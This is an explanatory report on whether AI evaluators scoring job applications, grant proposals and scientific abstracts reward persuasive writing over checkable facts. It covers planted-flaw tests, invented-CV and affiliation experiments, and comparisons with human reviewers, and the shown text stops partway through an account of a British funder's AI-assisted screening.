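# Do AI evaluators reward persuasive writing over checkable facts when they select people and projects?

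## Presentation, checkable facts, and how to tell which one moves a score

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to read and write language. Employers, research funders and universities now use these models to score applications, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers and arguments. A model used this way is an AI evaluator, which many papers call an "LLM judge". Human assessors have always had to decide how much good writing should count. It is still unclear how much it affects an AI evaluator's scores compared with facts that somebody could check, such as a degree, a sample size or a budget that adds up.

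### What goes in and what comes out

Whoever runs the selection gives the model instructions, the application text and usually a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns each score. The model returns a score and, in most set-ups, written reasons. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, built a typical set-up for hiring. Nine commercial models scored candidates from a CV and a cover letter on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 meant completely unqualified, 4 to 6 meant relevant background without enough specific experience, 7 or 8 meant a strong match and 9 or 10 meant a perfect fit. The researchers' software kept only the number from each reply.

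A review of a scientific paper is longer. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, gave the model instructions adapted from those of major AI conferences. The model listed strengths, weaknesses and suggestions, and gave four scores from 1 to 4 (for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity), a confidence score and an overall rating from 1 to 10.

In both procedures, as is usual, the model cannot look anything up. It works from the text in the prompt and what it learned in training, and it cannot call a former employer or open a dataset. This is easy to forget when its written reasons praise "strong evidence", because they read as if someone had checked that evidence.

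### Why organisations turned to AI evaluators

AI evaluators appeal largely because there are so many applications. Compared with 2022, twelve research funders in six countries received 17% more applications in 2024 and 57% more in 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who compiled the figures, think AI writing tools account for a significant part of the growth. They concede that nobody can yet pinpoint the link, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026).

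The European Research Council's latest call for early-career Starting Grants drew 7,710 proposals, 60.4% more than the year before, and its budget will fund about one in 20. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) adds that the council had widened its eligibility rules that year, so AI is not the only explanation for the increase. Recruiters also handle more applications, roughly 291 per hire compared with about 100 in early 2021, according to data from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports a dispute over a British research call in which AI rejected half the applications before any person read them.

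### Presentation and checkable facts

Presentation is everything about a submission that can change while its facts stay the same, including fluency, structure, tone, story and emotional appeal. Checkable facts are claims that someone could confirm or refute from the submission itself, a supplied record or an outside source. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides a research idea into substance (the problem, the mechanism and the contributions one could verify) and style (length, confidence, grand framing and talk of novelty). If only the style changes, a fair evaluator's score should barely change.

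Presentation and facts are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Ji and colleagues used a language model to restyle 600 research ideas, then asked two human annotators to inspect 320 of the rewrites. The annotators judged that 93.1% preserved the substance, but the figure fell to 87.5% for the most inflated style, which combined vision, novelty and practical promise. Some of the apparent effect of wording in such experiments may therefore come from facts added or lost in the rewrite, so small effects deserve more suspicion than large ones.

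Some traits can reflect either presentation or facts. Of all the features that Pagan and colleagues measured in cover letters alone, their evaluators rewarded similarity to the job advertisement most. An applicant can increase that similarity by repeating the advertisement's vocabulary, which is presentation, or by describing the parts of their career that matter for the job, which an employer has good reason to want.

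### Three levels of checking

What an evaluator can check depends on the documents and tools it has. With a single document, it can check only whether the contents are consistent. For example, a proposal might promise 200 interviews in its summary but budget for 40, or a CV might list two full-time jobs on different continents in the same year. With a second document, such as a transcript or a CV to set beside a cover letter, it can compare the two. It can confirm that a university awarded a degree only by consulting outside sources, which requires a search tool, a database or a telephone.

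Pagan and colleagues ran their evaluators with the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. With both, the model could compare the letter against the CV. With the letter alone, it could not tell a true claim from an invented one unless the letter contradicted itself. Ji and colleagues instead varied the background literature, providing none, a fixed pool of papers from the field, or up to 50 papers retrieved for the particular idea, all as titles and abstracts. Abstracts can help an evaluator judge whether an idea is new but are little use for judging whether the applicant's pilot experiment took place.

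Whether an evaluator ignores style is therefore separate from whether it checks facts. It could ignore prose quality completely and still give full credit for a degree the applicant made up.

### Wording effects and reversals

A wording effect is a change in score caused by presentation alone. Experimenters can measure it by restyling one submission and comparing the scores, as *Style over Substance?* does with research papers. This comparison cannot show whether wording affects scores more than facts do, because the research behind the paper stays the same. In a planted-flaw test, the experimenter inserts a known defect into a real submission and records whether the evaluator detects it. This measures the response to facts but not to wording.

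A crossed test varies both. Suppose an experimenter writes one application in four versions, with and without a real qualification, in plain and in polished prose. These average scores are invented:

| | Without the qualification | With the qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Plain writing | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Polished writing | 3.4 | 4.3 |

Polish adds 0.4 to the score and the qualification adds 0.9, so the plain application with the qualification gets 3.9 and the polished one without it gets 3.4. If the two effects were swapped, the polished application would get 3.9 and the plain one 3.4. That would be a reversal, where a well-presented submission with weaker facts scores above a plain one with stronger facts. Many headlines about AI evaluators report a wording effect in language that suggests a reversal.

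The table amounts to a simple equation:

score = b + wP + fF + noise

Here b is the base of 3.0, P is 1 for polished writing and 0 for plain, F is 1 if the application states the qualification and 0 if it does not, w is 0.4 and f is 0.9. The ratio w/f compares the effect of polish with the effect of the qualification. At 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, polish adds a little under half as much to the score as the qualification does. If the ratio is above 1, reversals happen on average: a polished application without the qualification outscores a plain one with it. The ratio applies only to a particular rewrite and a particular qualification, so it does not show that "style is worth 0.44 of substance" in general. F also records only whether the application states the qualification. If nobody checks, an invented qualification adds the same 0.9 as a real one, so a crossed test in which facts raise scores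 more than polish may only show that factual claims do, whether or not they are true.

The equation assumes that polish adds the same amount to every applicant's score. Four cells are enough to test that assumption. If the bottom-right score had been 4.8, polish would have added more for the qualified applicant.

An evaluator that scores the same application twice will often give two slightly different scores, and this noise can put the applicant without the qualification ahead. Suppose the noise in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.5 points. When both applicants write plainly, the one without the qualification scores higher about 10% of the time. If only that applicant's writing is polished, the figure rises to about 24%. The applicant with the qualification still scores higher on average, but polish more than doubles the chance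 of a reversal.

Pagan and colleagues found something close to this pattern with real CVs. On the CV alone, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher on average than moderate ones. The choice of AI model to write the cover letter moved scores far less. When evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writer gained 0.45 points over the average writer. Once they also saw the CV, the largest such gain fell to 0.12. (The real effects therefore do not simply add, since wording counts for less when there is a record to read.)

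The team then gave all the stronger candidates letters from one model and all the weaker candidates letters from another, and counted how many stronger candidates lost their place in the top 25 of 50. When one model wrote every letter, between 7.6% and 9.5% of the stronger candidates still lost their place. The worst of the 110 pairings added 7.3 percentage points, or about 1.8 candidates in 25. In that pairing, the difference in letters moved some weaker candidates ahead of stronger ones, but "stronger" means stronger by that evaluator's own reading of the CV, which nobody compared with a human recruiter's. Part of the difference between writers also reflects self-preference, an AI evaluator's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. Experiments on rewritten résumés isolate this effect better.

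Ji and colleagues use three measures. Their Style Bias Index is the average gap between the score of a restyled idea and the score of a neutral paraphrase. Their Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the better idea outscores a hollowed-out or flawed version. Their Adversarial Win Rate compares a strong, plainly written idea with a weak, persuasively written one, which is the diagonal comparison in the table above. Four general-purpose models averaged 0.566, 0.504 and 0.554 on these measures, respectively. The last two measures count a tie as a failure, so scores near 0.5 are not quite equivalent to random guessing.

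Supplying literature did not reliably help. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the four models, preferred the strong, plainly written idea in 75% of pairs with no background, but in only 42% with retrieved papers.

A low style score can also be misleading. OpenReviewer, a model tuned for scientific reviewing, had a Style Bias Index of only 0.078 on a fixed pool of papers because it gave nearly all of them the same mark. It scored zero on both of the other measures.

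### What a small bonus does to a selection

Scores matter to applicants because evaluators use a cutoff to select among them. If scores in a large pool follow a normal distribution and a funder selects the top 10%, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. A randomly chosen applicant who receives a bonus of 0.3 standard deviations for good writing needs an original score only 0.98 standard deviations above the average, which raises the chance of selection from 10% to about 16%. In general, the chance with the bonus is 1 − Φ(z − 0.3), where z is the cutoff in standard deviations above the average and Φ gives the share of the distribution below a point.

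| Share selected | Cutoff z | Chance with the bonus | Multiple of the ordinary chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 61.8% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 16.3% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 8.9% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.1% | 2.1 |

The same bonus raises an applicant's chance by a larger proportion as selection gets tighter. At the European Research Council's Starting Grants, where one in 20 applicants succeeds, it would nearly double that chance. But it changes the outcome only for applicants who would otherwise have fallen just below the cutoff, not for those in the middle of the pool.

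If everyone gets the bonus, the cutoff rises by 0.3 and nobody gains. If half the pool gets it and the funder still selects 10%, the polished half succeeds about 12.6% of the time and the plain half about 7.4%. Real evaluators do not give such uniform bonuses. When Ji and colleagues rewrote all 600 ideas in the same style and ranked them again, the membership of the top 30 changed by 15.9%, so the restyling, the noise or both moved some ideas more than others.

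The same bonus for polish also matters more when scores are closer together. Only about 5% of Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship proposals now fall below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* links this compression to AI-assisted writing, which it argues has separated a proposal's form from its scientific substance. If the standard deviation is 1.33 points, polish worth 0.4 points adds 0.3 standard deviations. If that spread were halved, the same 0.4 points would add 0.6 standard deviations and raise the applicant's chance at a 10% selection rate to about 25%.

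### Human baselines, and when polish is a fair signal

Concluding from these numbers that an AI evaluator is worse than the people it replaces would require a human baseline, meaning how human evaluators behave on the same or comparable material. Rank correlation is a common measure of how closely two evaluators put submissions in the same order, and it ranges from -1 to 1. When there are no ties, Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of submissions and d is the difference between a submission's two ranks. If one reviewer ranks five proposals 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

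*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.19 between an AI evaluator and individual grant reviewers, but the reviewers averaged just 0.24 with each other. High agreement can also mislead, because evaluators that reward the same style of prose will agree with one another whether or not they should reward it. Pagan and colleagues' nine evaluators correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 on candidate quality, but they also agreed at 0.63 on which AI model had written the best letter.

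People respond to presentation as well. The Northwestern Innovation Institute found that proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health, although applicants who use AI may differ in other ways. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a bid, mostly between $30 and $250. Before LLMs spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less.

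Those employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals, because tailoring took visible effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job. Economists call this a costly signal, one that carries information because good candidates find it more worthwhile to send. After LLMs spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where written proposals carry no information, the most able fifth of workers won jobs 19% less often and the least able fifth won them 14% more often.

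A wording effect can thus go from sensible to mistaken within a few years without changing size. An effect that is sensible when selecting press officers can also be a mistake when selecting laboratory technicians. Rewarding polish makes sense only if it still predicts performance, which can be checked only with data on what happened to the people selected. Human employers seem to have adjusted fairly quickly after the same platform launched an AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, starting in the first month, and fell most among experienced employers. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the platform, rose by 22%. An AI evaluator with a fixed rubric doesn't adjust until somebody compares its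 scores with results and rewrites the instructions.

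## Research proposals with planted flaws and abstracts with invented CVs

A reviewer can check much of a grant proposal without looking anything up, including whether the budget adds up, the timetable fits the work and the project matches the funder's call for proposals. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in these details in six real applications and recorded whether AI evaluators flagged them. All six came from one university's School of Computer Science and had gone to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Two had won funding, one had failed and three were awaiting a decision. The applications were unpublished, so they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

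### Forty-two ways to damage a proposal

The team planted 42 kinds of flaw, one at a time, in six groups:

- Funding flaws inflate or shrink budget lines, or remove the reasons for them.
- Timeline flaws squeeze tasks into unrealistic periods or run the project past the call's limit.
- Competency flaws remove or replace key staff, or delete evidence of their skills.
- Impact flaws swap the project's beneficiaries for irrelevant ones or cut its long-term outcomes.
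- Clarity flaws remove the expansions of acronyms, linking phrases, numbers and descriptions of method.
- Alignment flaws change the call for proposals, for example by adding a new requirement, so that an untouched proposal no longer fits it.

The clarity group includes both flaws in presentation and missing facts. One flaw deletes the phrase that links a sentence to the previous one, which changes only presentation. Another turns a survey of 1,250 participants in 15 countries into one of "many participants" in "several countries", which deletes two checkable facts. A low detection rate for clarity could therefore mean that the evaluator overlooks bad prose, missing facts or both.

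### One flaw, from insertion to verdict

The paper's appendix gives an example budget of £25,000, with £20,000 from the funder and £5,000 from the applicants' organisation. A single table allots £13,000 to staff and lists staffing at 40% of full time. One flawed version changes the 40% to 1% but leaves every sum of money the same, so the £13,000 now buys one-fortieth of the work.

The AI evaluator scores the flawed proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (exceptional) and justifies the score in writing. Three other language models then judge this review, using a description of the flaw and a record of what changed in the proposal. Each marks the review correct (worth 1), partial (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the majority verdict becomes the final mark.

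A review objecting that 1% of a post cannot cost £13,000 would count as correct, and a vague remark about staffing levels might count as partial. Praise for the project's lean staffing or a request for more budget detail that could apply to any proposal would count as incorrect.

So the AI judges are marking another AI evaluator, but their task is much easier because they are given the flaw and only have to look for it in the review. On 50 cases that a person also marked, two of the three judges agreed with that person every time. The third agreed less often, with a kappa of 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

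### Most flaws went unmentioned

Thorne and colleagues compared three ways of reviewing, all using GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. Because the proposals were confidential, the team ran the model on isolated machines. In the single-pass set-up, the model read the whole proposal, the call and UKRI's guidelines at once. Together these often came to more than 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

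In the section-by-section set-up, the model separately reviewed four bundles covering the research plan, the team, the costs and the ethics. In the "council of personas", it reviewed the proposal five times in different roles: a cost analyst, an ethics assessor, a technology enthusiast, a methodological sceptic and an impact champion. It then ranked the reviews without knowing which role had written each one, and finally combined them as chair.

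Over 7,347 reviews of flawed proposals, the detection rate was 21.2%. Section-by-section review averaged 0.29 and the other two set-ups 0.17 each. The published counts, with half credit for partial detections, give these rates for each group of flaws:

| Planted flaw | Single pass | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
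| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Competency | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

The best result, an average of 0.41 for alignment flaws, is the least informative about applicants because the team planted those flaws in the call. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included many such calls, so it could recognise an unusual one. A simpler explanation may be that the call requires something the proposal never mentions, so the model only has to compare two documents in the same prompt. Without the alignment flaws, overall detection falls to about 18%.

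Only about 10% of competency flaws drew a complaint, which may worry a funder that wants to know whether a team can do the work, but some of these flaws would be hard for anyone to see. In the appendix's example, the flaw is a deleted sentence about a researcher's expertise in efficient model architectures and distributed training. The researcher still has publications at three leading conferences, a senior conference role and a record of managing large grants, so a reviewer who had never seen the original would have little reason to object. A deleted strength may leave no sign in the text, unlike the 1% staffing figure, which creates a contradiction. This probably explains some of the gap in detection between funding and competency flaws, though replacing a key member of staff should be easier to notice than deleting a sentence.

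Clarity flaws averaged 0.06, and none of the three set-ups ever flagged a missing acronym expansion or a missing linking phrase. Yet before designing the flaws, the team asked four experienced members of EPSRC's reviewing college to assess sections of the original proposals. These reviewers complained several times about unexplained acronyms and dense technical passages. The team never showed the flawed versions to human reviewers, so nobody knows how many of the 42 flaws a human panel would have caught.

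These results look more like insensitivity to flaws than a preference for polished writing. An evaluator that gave a lot of weight to good prose should react to damaged prose, and this one rarely did. It also missed most of the damaged budgets and timetables. Thorne and colleagues think the model infers the meaning of an undefined term from context and continues, even when the term is a random abbreviation. If so, an applicant who leaves out the sample size may lose very little, because the model reads the vague version much like the precise one. The experiment cannot rule out a preference for polished writing, though, because the team never made a proposal more persuasive than the original.

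Six proposals from one department, tested on one small model, are also a narrow basis for general conclusions about grant review, and larger commercial models may do much better. Thorne and colleagues call their detection rates upper bounds because some of the flaws are cruder than real applicants' mistakes. A travel budget that jumps from £1,800 to £55,000 fits that description, but a deleted linking phrase fits it less well.

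### Noticing a flaw and marking it down

Mentioning a flaw in a review and lowering the score can happen separately, and the score matters more to an applicant. Thorne and colleagues measure the change in score as the original proposal's score minus the flawed version's, but they publish no results on it for any flaw or group of flaws. They do report how consistent the scores were, which gives an indirect hint.

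Their measure of consistency is the intra-class correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between documents. The rest is noise from one run to the next. In simplified form:

reliability = variance between documents / (variance between documents + variance within documents)

For single-pass review this is 0.13/(0.13 + 0.80), or 0.14. The council managed 0.11 and section-by-section review 0.50.

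A within-document variance of 0.80 means a standard deviation of about 0.89 points. If the noise is roughly normal, two single-pass reviews of the same proposal will differ by about one point on average. On EPSRC's scale, one point separates "very good" from "good", so an applicant's result could easily depend on which run the funder used.

The variance between documents was only 0.13, a standard deviation of about 0.36 points. That covers the differences between six research projects as well as the differences between all the flaws. Single-pass scores can therefore hardly have separated a proposal with an absurd budget from one with an unexplained acronym. (If every flaw had cost the same number of points, this figure would barely show it, so it doesn't prove that the flaws went unpunished.)

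### Section-by-section review as a remedy

Reviewing proposals section by section raised both flaw detection and reliability. At the medium reasoning setting, it used about 1.8 times as many tokens as reviewing them in a single pass, and the council, in which one model played five roles, used almost eight times as many. The council's scores were statistically indistinguishable from single-pass scores, so the five roles seem to miss much the same flaws as one role.

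A funder could instead run the single-pass review several times and average the scores. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviews as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one. A single-pass review has a reliability of 0.14, so averaging about six would raise it to 0.49, roughly what one section-by-section review achieves. Those six reviews would use more than three times as many tokens as the section-by-section review. Averaging would also only make the score more consistent, and would not help the model catch the clarity flaws it misses 99% of the time.

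The most likely explanation for the improvement is that language models reason less well over long inputs, which was why the team split the proposals. Detection rose most, proportionally, for impact and clarity flaws, which often consist of a few changed words in a long document. But section-by-section review was also harsher. Its scores were about 1.2 points lower than those of the other set-ups, and 48% of the claims in its reviews were negative, compared with 42% for single-pass review and 17% for human reviewers.

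Thorne and colleagues interpret the higher detection rate as a sign that the harsher reviewer was also more accurate. That may be right, since the judges gave no credit for vague criticism. But a reviewer that complains more will catch more planted flaws, and Thorne and colleagues did not count how often the same complaints appeared in reviews of the original proposals. People with reviewing experience who rated individual claims tended to agree less with the AI's criticisms than with its praise. The AI reviews also dwelt on compliance matters, such as data governance, that experienced reviewers usually consider too minor to raise with a panel.

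Splitting a proposal into bundles also makes it harder to detect mismatches between the plan and the budget. The bundle on costs contained the summary, the resources, the core team and the facilities, but not the full research plan, so a model could catch a mismatch only if the summary repeated the relevant details of the plan. A funder adopting this approach would probably want another pass that compares the budget and timetable directly with the plan.

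### Impressive CVs, modest CVs and famous names

Removing evidence about a researcher drew few comments, but adding evidence can still change scores. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) found this by attaching invented CVs to real scientific abstracts. The study used 500 recent abstracts, 100 each from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology. A language model wrote two fictional CVs for each first author, one impressive and one modest, both unrelated to the person's real career.

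Four models scored each abstract on ten criteria from 1 to 5, first with only the author's name and then with each CV in turn. The models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now more than two years old. In a further experiment, Sajeva and Merialdo had the models score 1,000 abstracts, first without an author and then under the name of a randomly assigned famous living researcher in the field. Each scoring used a fresh session, so no model could compare the two versions.

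The modest CVs lowered scores, and the impressive CVs and famous names raised them. The modest CVs produced the most statistically significant changes, famous names came second, and impressive CVs had the smallest effect. The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Impressive CV | Modest CV | Famous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Moderate rise | No significant fall overall | Moderate rise |
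| Llama3-70B | Largest rise | Fall | Large rise in most fields |
| Mixtral-8x7B | No significant rise | Among the largest falls | Moderate rise |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No significant rise | Among the largest falls | Consistent rise |

The smallest model, Llama3-8B, was the least affected overall. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models are more open to bias because they learn more about researchers and institutions in training, though they do not claim to have established the cause. Their suggestion explains the effect of famous names better than the effect of invented CVs, which the models could not have seen before.

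These shifts are hard to defend because the scoring criteria include grammar and spelling, the accuracy of the title, and whether the abstract keeps to its research question. An author's career cannot change an abstract's grammar. The CVs were also fictional, so they were no evidence even for a criterion such as originality, where a reviewer might argue that a researcher's record is a reasonable clue when the abstract is short. Some of the models still let these unchecked credentials affect how they scored the writing.

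If the pattern holds elsewhere, an applicant would gain less by inventing an impressive career than they would lose by honestly describing a modest one. That comparison is shaky, however, because Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. They did this because many abstracts scored 5 on several criteria from the start and had no room to rise.

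This risks regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme the second time. Suppose a model would give an abstract 4.0 on average over many slightly different prompts, but gave it 3.6 with the first. Almost any change to the prompt will tend to raise the score, even if it adds nothing relevant about the author. High scores will tend to fall for the same reason, and an abstract with straight 5s cannot rise. Each model gave identical scores when Sajeva and Merialdo repeated a run with the same prompt, but adding a CV changes the prompt, so scores could still regress. A third CV, neutral and of similar length, would have shown how much of the shift came from the credentials.

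The detailed results also involve up to 200 significance tests per experiment (ten criteria, four models and five fields). At the usual 5% threshold, about ten of those would come out significant by chance. The paper's overall summary covers every abstract, which avoids the selection problem, and it shows shifts of similar size across the five fields.

### Swapping one university for another

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the amount of author information the same and changing only its content. GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten papers from a leading general science journal under 40 invented author names. Each name appeared with Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. The researchers ran every combination 50 times and collected 402,500 responses.

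Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in every field. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Adding an author line cut recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate, when averaged over all the invented authors, half of whom were at the little-known universities. This is a good reason to be careful with experiments that compare a CV with no CV.

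Prestigious affiliations don't bias every model on every kind of paper. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* reports no affiliation bias in any of the models it covers, with only negligible differences between affiliations. One model, Qwen 2.5, put more papers in the bottom quarter when they listed a prestigious affiliation.

Journals can remove names and addresses before a model reads a paper, but the model may still recognize who wrote it. Before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts of ten papers, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of them without internet access. Hiding identities is harder for research funders. UKRI's reviewers, for example, are supposed to score applicants' track records, so they need to see them. A funder that uses an AI evaluator to score track records would need to verify the CVs first.

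## AI scoring of real grant applications, and funders that used it to reject

Tests with planted flaws and invented CVs show how an AI evaluator reacts to changes that a researcher chose. Researchers can also give the evaluator real grant applications that experts have already scored, and measure how closely its scores match theirs. Two funders have already used AI scores to help decide which applications don't get a full expert review.

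### Six models and 2,267 British applications

Mike Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues ran six models on 2,267 applications to four open funding calls from 2023, two run by EPSRC and two by UKRI's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). The applications were confidential, so the team worked in an offline computing environment controlled by UKRI. This limited them to small and medium-sized models that anyone can download: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, plus DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. All six are far weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026.

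The prompts used UKRI's assessment criteria. The Gemma models scored each application ten times with slightly different prompts, and the researchers averaged the results. UKRI supplied only the vision and approach sections of each application, whereas human reviewers had the whole application. The prompts still covered the applicant team's capability and the justification of costs, although the models had no section on either.

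The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, did best. Its rank correlation was 0.26 with the average reviewer score and 0.17 with the average score from the funding panel. It did worse against individual people, and worse than they did against each other:

| Call | Applications | Gemma and one reviewer | Two reviewers | Gemma and one panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
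| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

By the team's calculation, these numbers mean that, given a pair of applications, Gemma would choose the one with the higher average reviewer score about 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the call, compared with 50% by chance.

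Gemma's 0.26 with the average reviewer score looks slightly better than the 0.24 between two reviewers, but the comparison is unfair to the reviewers. Averaging several people's scores cancels out some of their individual quirks, which makes the average easier to agree with. If a model correlates at r with one reviewer, and reviewers correlate at h with each other, its correlation with the average of k reviewers is roughly:

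r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)h))

With three reviewers and the unrounded values of 0.186 for r and 0.242 for h, the formula gives 0.26, which matches the team's result. If another human reviewer took Gemma's place, it would give 0.34. Gemma also had the advantage of scoring each application ten times, while a human reviewer scores it once.

The gap between Gemma and the panellists is wider, partly because of how panels work. Panellists see the reviewers' scores and comments before they give their own first scores. This shared information, which Gemma never had, probably pushes their scores closer together, so the figure of 0.38 overstates how far panellists would agree if they judged independently.

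All the models gave higher scores than the reviewers, and most used a narrower range of the scale. In the first EPSRC call, reviewers averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while the largest Gemma model averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets of scores were roughly normally distributed, a pass mark of 4 would fail about a third of applications on the reviewers' scores and under 1% on Gemma's, so a funder would have to use the model's ranking and ignore its raw scores.

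When scores are bunched together, wording also has more influence on the ranking. A rewrite that added 0.1 points to Gemma's score would raise an application by a third of a standard deviation. The team didn't test any rewrites, so the actual effect could be smaller or larger.

### Why agreement cannot separate wording from facts

If the quality of applicants' prose and the reviewers' average score each correlate at 0.5 with the merit of the projects, the scores of a model that judges only prose will correlate with the reviewers' at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is almost exactly Gemma's result. A model that ignores prose and assesses the research method will also reach 0.25 if its scores correlate at 0.5 with merit.

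Both calculations assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the quality of the prose. If reviewers like good writing for its own sake, the model that judges only prose will agree with them more closely than the model that assesses the method, and a funder that compares the two only on agreement would pick the wrong one.

If AI writing assistants made every applicant's prose equally good, the model that relies on prose could no longer tell applications apart, while the model that relies on method would work as before. Applications from 2023 come from the early months of that change, so even a high correlation on them would be weak evidence of how a model would perform on this year's applications.

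Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, came closer to finding out what the models base their scores on. They used 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council's 1994 round, which are available under Sweden's law on public access to official documents. Six models scored each application from 0 to 4 on its research question, its method and the applicant's competence. The models scored two versions of each application, one with only the title and summary and one that also included the main text, and the researchers averaged five attempts at each version.

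Across the models, the average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.22. The highest was 0.33, from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma when it was given only titles and summaries. With the full text, Gemma's correlation was 0.24. The sample is too small to prove that the full text lowered the correlation, but no model did clearly better with it. A summary leaves out most of what a reviewer could check about a method, such as how the applicant will choose patients or measure the outcome. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses" and not evaluations in any meaningful sense.

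The models' scores for competence tended to correlate weakly with the experts', even though the researchers had removed personal information from the applications. Some applicants may have described their earlier work in the main text, but the models had no CVs. They must have inferred much of an applicant's ability from the project and how the applicant described it.

That doesn't mean the models were rewarding style. For applications written in Swedish, they read Gemma's English translation, which kept less of the applicant's own phrasing. Subject matter may explain some of the agreement. Sandström and Thelwall note that in research on published papers, models may pick up on topics or methods that experts in a field tend to value. A fashionable topic is neither good writing nor evidence that the applicant can do the work, so a crossed test that varied only wording and facts would miss its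 effect.

The Swedish evidence is weak in other ways. The applications are 32 years old, went to several panels with different aims and came from a small community in which reviewers may have known the applicants. Two panels scored the same application in only 26 cases, so the estimate of their agreement, 0.62, is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.81).

### Human reviewers and AI-assisted proposals

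Both comparisons use expert scores as the benchmark, and experts may reward wording too. The Northwestern Innovation Institute's finding about the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) comes from Qian and colleagues (2026). Proposals with heavier AI involvement were more likely to win NIH funding, and their ideas were less distinctive. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the other main American funder of academic research, AI involvement was not linked to funding.

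This is only an association, because researchers chose how much to use AI. Heavy users may also have had bigger laboratories, more experience applying for grants, or projects in better-funded fields, any of which could raise their success rate even if the prose didn't influence reviewers.

Even if AI assistance did cause the extra funding at the NIH, wording might not be the reason. The less distinctive ideas suggest that AI may have changed the projects as well as the prose, and a cautious panel might prefer a familiar project however it is described. The NSF result also counts against the idea that human reviewers everywhere favor AI prose, though the two agencies fund different fields and use different reviewers. A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to read one of two versions of the same project, one of them with AI-polished prose.

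### How CRANE came to reject half its applicants

Some funders have acted before anyone has run such tests. CRANE (2026), a British cybersecurity research network funded by EPSRC, opened a call for pilot projects on 15 June. It had about £580,000 to distribute in grants of up to £50,000, for projects of up to nine months. Applicants had until 31 July to submit a financial summary and a proposal of up to 4,000 words, and CRANE hoped to announce the results by 11 September.

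CRANE let applicants use AI to write their proposals and told them that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

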